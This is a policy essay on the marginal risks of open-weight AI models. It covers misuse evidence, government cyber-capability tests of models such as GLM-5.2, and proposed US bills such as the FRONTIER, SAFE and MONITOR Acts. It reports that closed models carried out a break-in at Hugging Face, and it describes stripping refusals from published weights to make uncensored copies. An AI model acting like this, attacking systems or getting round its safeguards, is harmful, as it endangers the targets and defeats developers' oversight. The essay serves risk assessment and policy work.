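The clearest documented harm involves sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, and one Telegram bot had generated over 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020. Open image generators made the problem worse because users can fine-tune them to depict a particular person. Once someone shares a fine-tuned version, people with no technical skill can use it. Kapoor and colleagues cite several incidents with real victims and judge the marginal risk to be considerable.

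A language model's refusals would not have prevented those images. But the altered generators spread much as uncensored language models do, with a few skilled people making versions that many others download. The case shows that open weights can add serious harm even when older tools already exist, because the new ones are much easier to use.

For language models, much of the evidence of harm consists of claims and demonstrations. Meta showed that an early version of Llama 2's assistant would write a scam email, but nobody lost money to it. The spear-phishing study that Kapoor and colleagues checked didn't discuss existing defences, although email filters can catch scams whether a person or a model wrote them. Many of the applications built on uncensored models look malicious, but their presence on GitHub doesn't show that they have harmed anyone.

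The evidence on extremism is similar. The person in a pro-ISIS chat room who said they had researched explosives with an uncensored model may have been boasting. On biological weapons, Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which language models didn't give people significantly better access to the necessary information than the internet alone. They add that information may not be the main obstacle to an attack. The models tested in those studies are now more than two years old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

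OpenAI's closed models carried out the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which caused real harm. The break-in is evidence of what capable models can do, but only indirect evidence of the danger from open ones.

Some misuse of open language models probably goes undocumented. Someone who receives a scam email can't tell which model wrote it, and developers have no record of what people do with a model on a private computer. The lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that little harm occurs. It is also a weak reason to restrict every open model, since there would be few documented cases if people rarely misused them.

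### How far open models trail in hacking

Direct tests of ability don't have this problem. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that leading open models are about as good at hacking as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

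The estimate comes from two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. Their difficulty ranged from tasks for people with some technical background to those for experts with at least ten years' experience. At every level, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex from four months earlier.

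The second kind of test measured how far a model could get through a whole attack without help. In one, the model had to complete 32 steps to take over a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a task that AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best closed models for hacking even when it came out.

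The simulated networks had no staff trying to stop the attack, so these tests exaggerate what a model could do against a well-defended company. The comparison also includes no closed models newer than February 2026. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and AISI says its results don't predict whether open models will match them.

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, also placed GLM-5.2's hacking ability close to that of Opus 4.6. It found a larger gap between GLM-5.2 and newer closed models. ExploitBench gives a model a known flaw in the engine that runs web code in Chrome, along with the update that fixes it, and scores how powerful an attack the model can build. CTF-Archive is a collection of difficult hacking puzzles.

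| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

CAISI tested versions of the closed models without the filters that companies put around them, so the scores compare the models' capabilities alone. In practice, a criminal has to get past the filters on a hosted model but can run GLM-5.2 without any, so the open model's disadvantage may be smaller than the table suggests.

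Open models are also cheaper to use. AISI estimates that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with either of the two Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A cheap model that often fails can still be useful to an attacker who can afford to try many targets.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had trained it specifically to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai reported a score of 84.5 percent on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It came third on ExploitBench, behind both.

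Z.ai's scores for GLM-5.3 aren't directly comparable with CAISI's for GLM-5.2. According to the model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai combined the model's results on each ExploitBench task across three revisions, which can only raise the score. An attacker may need only one working exploit, so even the 12 percent success rate that Anthropic measured for GLM-5.3's browser exploits could be enough.

### What refusals add in cyber and biology

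The government tests suggest that GLM-5.2's refusals make little difference to a competent hacker. The model refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests that CAISI tried. But it never refused any of 10 exploit-building tasks, which didn't mention a malicious purpose. AISI also reports that safeguards barely got in the way of its tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks, but not consistently.

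An uncensored copy of GLM-5.2 is therefore probably not much more useful to a skilled attacker than the original. Most of the marginal risk comes from publishing a model with these abilities, with or without refusals. The refusals may still stop a beginner who states a malicious purpose.

Refusals may matter more in biology. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. But CAISI didn't check whether the answers were accurate, so the results don't show that the answers would help anyone.

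### What defenders can do with the time

AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare. Companies and agencies with access to the best closed models can look for flaws and fix them before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

How much this helps depends on how quickly people install updates. ExploitBench measures attacks on flaws that already have a fix, and these attacks work only on machines where the fix hasn't been installed. A bank that updates its computers within days is fairly safe from them, but a small clinic that updates twice a year could still be exposed after four months.

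People who defend open models argue that defenders need the same tools as attackers, as Hugging Face's staff did when hosted models blocked their investigation. This seems right about capable open models, but it doesn't show that developers should publish the strongest ones immediately. Kapoor and colleagues based their low estimate for 2024 on the assumption that defenders would have better tools than attackers. Publishing the best available model to everyone at once removes that advantage. Defenders would benefit more if they got the model before the public did, provided that early access went to more than a few large companies.

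### Whom the proposed rules restrain

The proposed rules differ mainly in whom they restrict. The first has already been tried, and Congress has not passed any of the bills.

| Rule | Whom it restrains | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Short delay before publishing weights | Everyone except selected partners | Ends when the weights come out |
| Vetted access to a hosted model | Users who haven't registered | Doesn't cover models already published |
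| Removal by a hosting site | People who share altered models | Copies can move to other sites |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Developers of very large models | Misses most open models if they use less computing |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers of frontier models | Most measures start after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Approval can't be withdrawn from downloaded copies |
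| Antitrust safe harbour | Companies that ask for it | Voluntary |

### Z.ai's delay and vetted access

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it said it would delay the public release by about two weeks to run more security checks and strengthen the model's safeguards. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that only selected partners and verified users could use its most sensitive hacking functions at first. Z.ai published the weights on 25 August after a delay of 11 days, three days before its deadline, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

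Eleven days is much shorter than the gap of several months that AISI measured. The delay gave Z.ai a last chance to find a reason not to publish, and it let partners use the model to check their own systems before attackers had it. But few organisations could find and fix many flaws and distribute the repairs in that time. Once the weights were public, the restriction to verified users no longer protected anything in them, and the start-up Abliteration has since built an uncensored product on them.

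The licence doesn't replace the delay. noze describes it as close to the permissive MIT licence, apart from a clause that applies above 10 billion dollars. That clause might affect a very large company, but it wouldn't deter a criminal.

OpenAI and Anthropic chose a more permanent restriction. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that both require organisations to register before using the models most capable of building exploits. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the GLM-5.3 launch by warning about open models whose hacking skills are at or near the state of the art. OpenAI competes with Z.ai, so his warning also served its commercial interests, but AISI has no such interests and describes much the same danger.

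Registration works as long as a company keeps its model on its own servers, where it can cut off anyone who misuses it. It disadvantages people who can't easily prove they are legitimate, such as an independent researcher or a volunteer who maintains free software. It also leaves the company to decide who counts as a defender, which is close to what Weidmann complained about.

Vetted access could also be a compromise for base models. Researchers who want to measure the effects of post-training could study an unpublished base model on the developer's servers. That wouldn't help a novelist who wants to write in private, or a community that wants to build its own assistant. But it would be better for researchers than having no access, which is their situation with the base models of Phi-4 and gpt-oss.

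### Rules for hosting sites

A site such as Hugging Face can restrict altered models without restricting the originals. Kapoor and colleagues favour this approach for sexual imagery. They think it is no longer feasible to stop the spread of image generators, many of which can run on a phone or laptop. But they think it is feasible and warranted to crack down on versions made to produce sexual images of real people, which have hardly any legitimate use.

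Uncensored language models are a harder case because the same model can help a novelist, a security tester or a fraudster. A site could reasonably start with models that their makers advertise for attacking other people's systems. A rule against such advertising would be fairly easy to apply, but a maker could get around it by changing the model's description.

A few accounts produce most unguarded models, so the supply looks easy to disrupt, but copies of the models can remain available after the accounts are gone. Removal mostly makes the models harder to find, so it should work better against casual users than against someone with a definite plan.

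Removing altered copies also does little to prevent hacking if the original model already builds exploits, as GLM-5.2 does. To reduce that risk, a site would have to restrict popular models from major companies, which would take away a tool its own staff have needed.

### The FRONTIER Act

Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reports that the White House exempted American open models from its guidelines for new frontier models, so government testing before release doesn't cover them. Three bills would create a more formal system. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, all three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation system for advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models.

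The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* defines deployment as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", so publishing weights counts as deployment. It also lists the release of a model's weights as an example of a substantial modification. A company that had offered a model online for a year and then decided to publish its weights could therefore face new duties.

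The main duty would be to publish a report on the model's abilities, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says every covered developer would have to do this by the time it deployed a new model. Larger developers would also have to write a safety plan and pay for an annual audit. The largest, with revenue of more than $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would need continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation.

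The definition of a covered model doesn't require post-training, so a large enough base model would count. The developer would have to report on it but wouldn't have to add refusals. The July text also excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model, so a company could probably share an unpublished base model with selected researchers.

The text covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Arcee's Trinity Large, with about 400 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens, would have needed at most

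6 × 400 billion × 17 trillion ≈ 4 × 10²⁵ operations

in pretraining, or about 40 percent of the threshold. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, so its pretraining would have crossed the threshold only with about 52 trillion tokens, even if it used every parameter for every token. The bill also counts post-training, which can require a lot of computing, so these figures don't settle the matter. But the model that caused so much alarm in August may well have fallen outside the bill. The July text would let the regulator raise the threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing.

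The effect on people who alter open models is less clear. The count includes both the original training and any later fine-tuning. Read literally, this could make a hobbyist who removes refusals from a covered model a covered developer who owes a report, with fines of up to a million dollars a day. The drafters may not have intended this.

### How the FRONTIER Act handles marginal risk

The July text's definition of "catastrophic risk" includes a form of marginal risk. The risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in property damage, from a single incident. For weapons, a model counts only if it gives help that "is not publicly available". The text also excludes information that people can find in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. A developer therefore couldn't use this exclusion just because another open model already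 gives the same answer. This keeps the baseline partly fixed as more models are released, which limits the problem of many small additions to risk.

Unlike Kapoor and colleagues' method, the standard for outside assessments also considers whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore count the value of open weights to science or to defenders.

Most of the everyday harms that critics of uncensored models discuss would fall well below the bill's definition. It wouldn't cover a scam that ruins one family, a chatbot that encourages one user's suicide or a set of sexual images of one woman. That seems reasonable for a law about disasters, but safety training, hosting sites and ordinary criminal law would still have to deal with these harms.

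The emergency powers would also work better on closed models. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days at first and then for 90 days at a time. A company can switch off a model it hosts, but it can only stop distributing new copies of an open one. To keep people from using an open model, the government would have to act before it was published, and the July text doesn't require developers to get permission first.

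Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three current bills, with no binding federal safety standards. The July version would have blocked some state laws on frontier AI, but none of the current bills would override stronger state laws.

### The SAFE and MONITOR bills

The SAFE AI Act would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them, according to Hashim and colleagues. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Targeted News Service reports that the act's three sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft on 2 December.

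If evaluators tested only the finished version of an open model, it could pass because it refused dangerous requests, even though users could remove the refusals after its release. A useful test would measure what the model can do with its refusals removed, as OpenAI's test of gpt-oss did. This would also be fairer to base models, which might otherwise fail for lacking refusals that offer little protection against a determined user.

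The bill would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. A company can watch for such actions and correct them when it runs the model itself, but not when users run their own copies of published weights. Few companies would publish a capable model if they were also liable for altered copies. However, if any alteration ended their liability, developers would have less reason to consider alterations they could easily have predicted.

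The sponsors say they want to stop dangerous models quickly. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises emergency powers against models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Those powers would begin almost at once, but Hashim and colleagues say most other measures would take 18 months to begin. At the pace AISI measured, open models would match today's best closed models long before then.

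Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues call this a full licensing system that would, in effect, formalise what the Trump administration already does. Approval before release suits open weights better than emergency orders do, because nobody can recall the copies once the weights are out. For the same reason, a cautious regulator would probably demand more evidence for open models than for hosted ones. The Act's effect on open models would depend heavily on whether they kept their reported exemption from the current review.

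### Objections to the bills and the safe-harbour proposal

The most practical objection to such laws is that many of the best open models come from China. An American rule could discourage American companies from publishing weights while users went on downloading Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM. The FRONTIER Act's July text covers developers that operate in "interstate or foreign commerce", which might include Chinese ones, but they would be much harder to fine than American companies.

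Supporters of open models also worry that rules aimed at the dangers of these models will benefit companies that sell closed ones, and Andrew Ng has asked people to defend open models against lobbying. Supporters can also point to the benefits that would be lost, since Kapoor and colleagues credit open models with spreading decisions about acceptable behaviour among more people, helping science and innovation, and allowing outsiders to inspect the technology. These are good reasons to set a high threshold for restrictions and to apply the same tests to closed models, but they don't justify exempting an open model that fails a serious test of its abilities, because the developer can't withdraw it after release.

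*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, proposes an incentive instead of a ban. Leading American companies want an antitrust exemption that would let them cooperate against security threats and against Chinese firms that copy their models. In exchange, the proposal would require companies that use the exemption to publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

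The argument is that developers choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are too irregular to plan around. The companies don't publish even their older models, partly because they fear rivals will train on the output. Regular releases would also lower prices, since any company with servers could offer the models. The Manhattan Institute hopes to replace models that follow Beijing's content rules with American ones, which it says are harder to manipulate.

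This proposal would probably appeal most to people who want open weights, because it would increase the supply of capable models while still requiring tests before release. If the schedule kept open releases several months behind the closed frontier, defenders would also have some time to prepare. The marginal risk might then be small, since comparable Chinese models would often already be available, although that comparison has the problem of the moving baseline.

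Depending on the terms, a company could satisfy the schedule with weak models, or stop using the exemption whenever publishing became inconvenient. Unless the agreement also named base models, a company could meet a duty to publish "capable open-weight versions" by releasing only finished assistants, which would not help people who want the base model.
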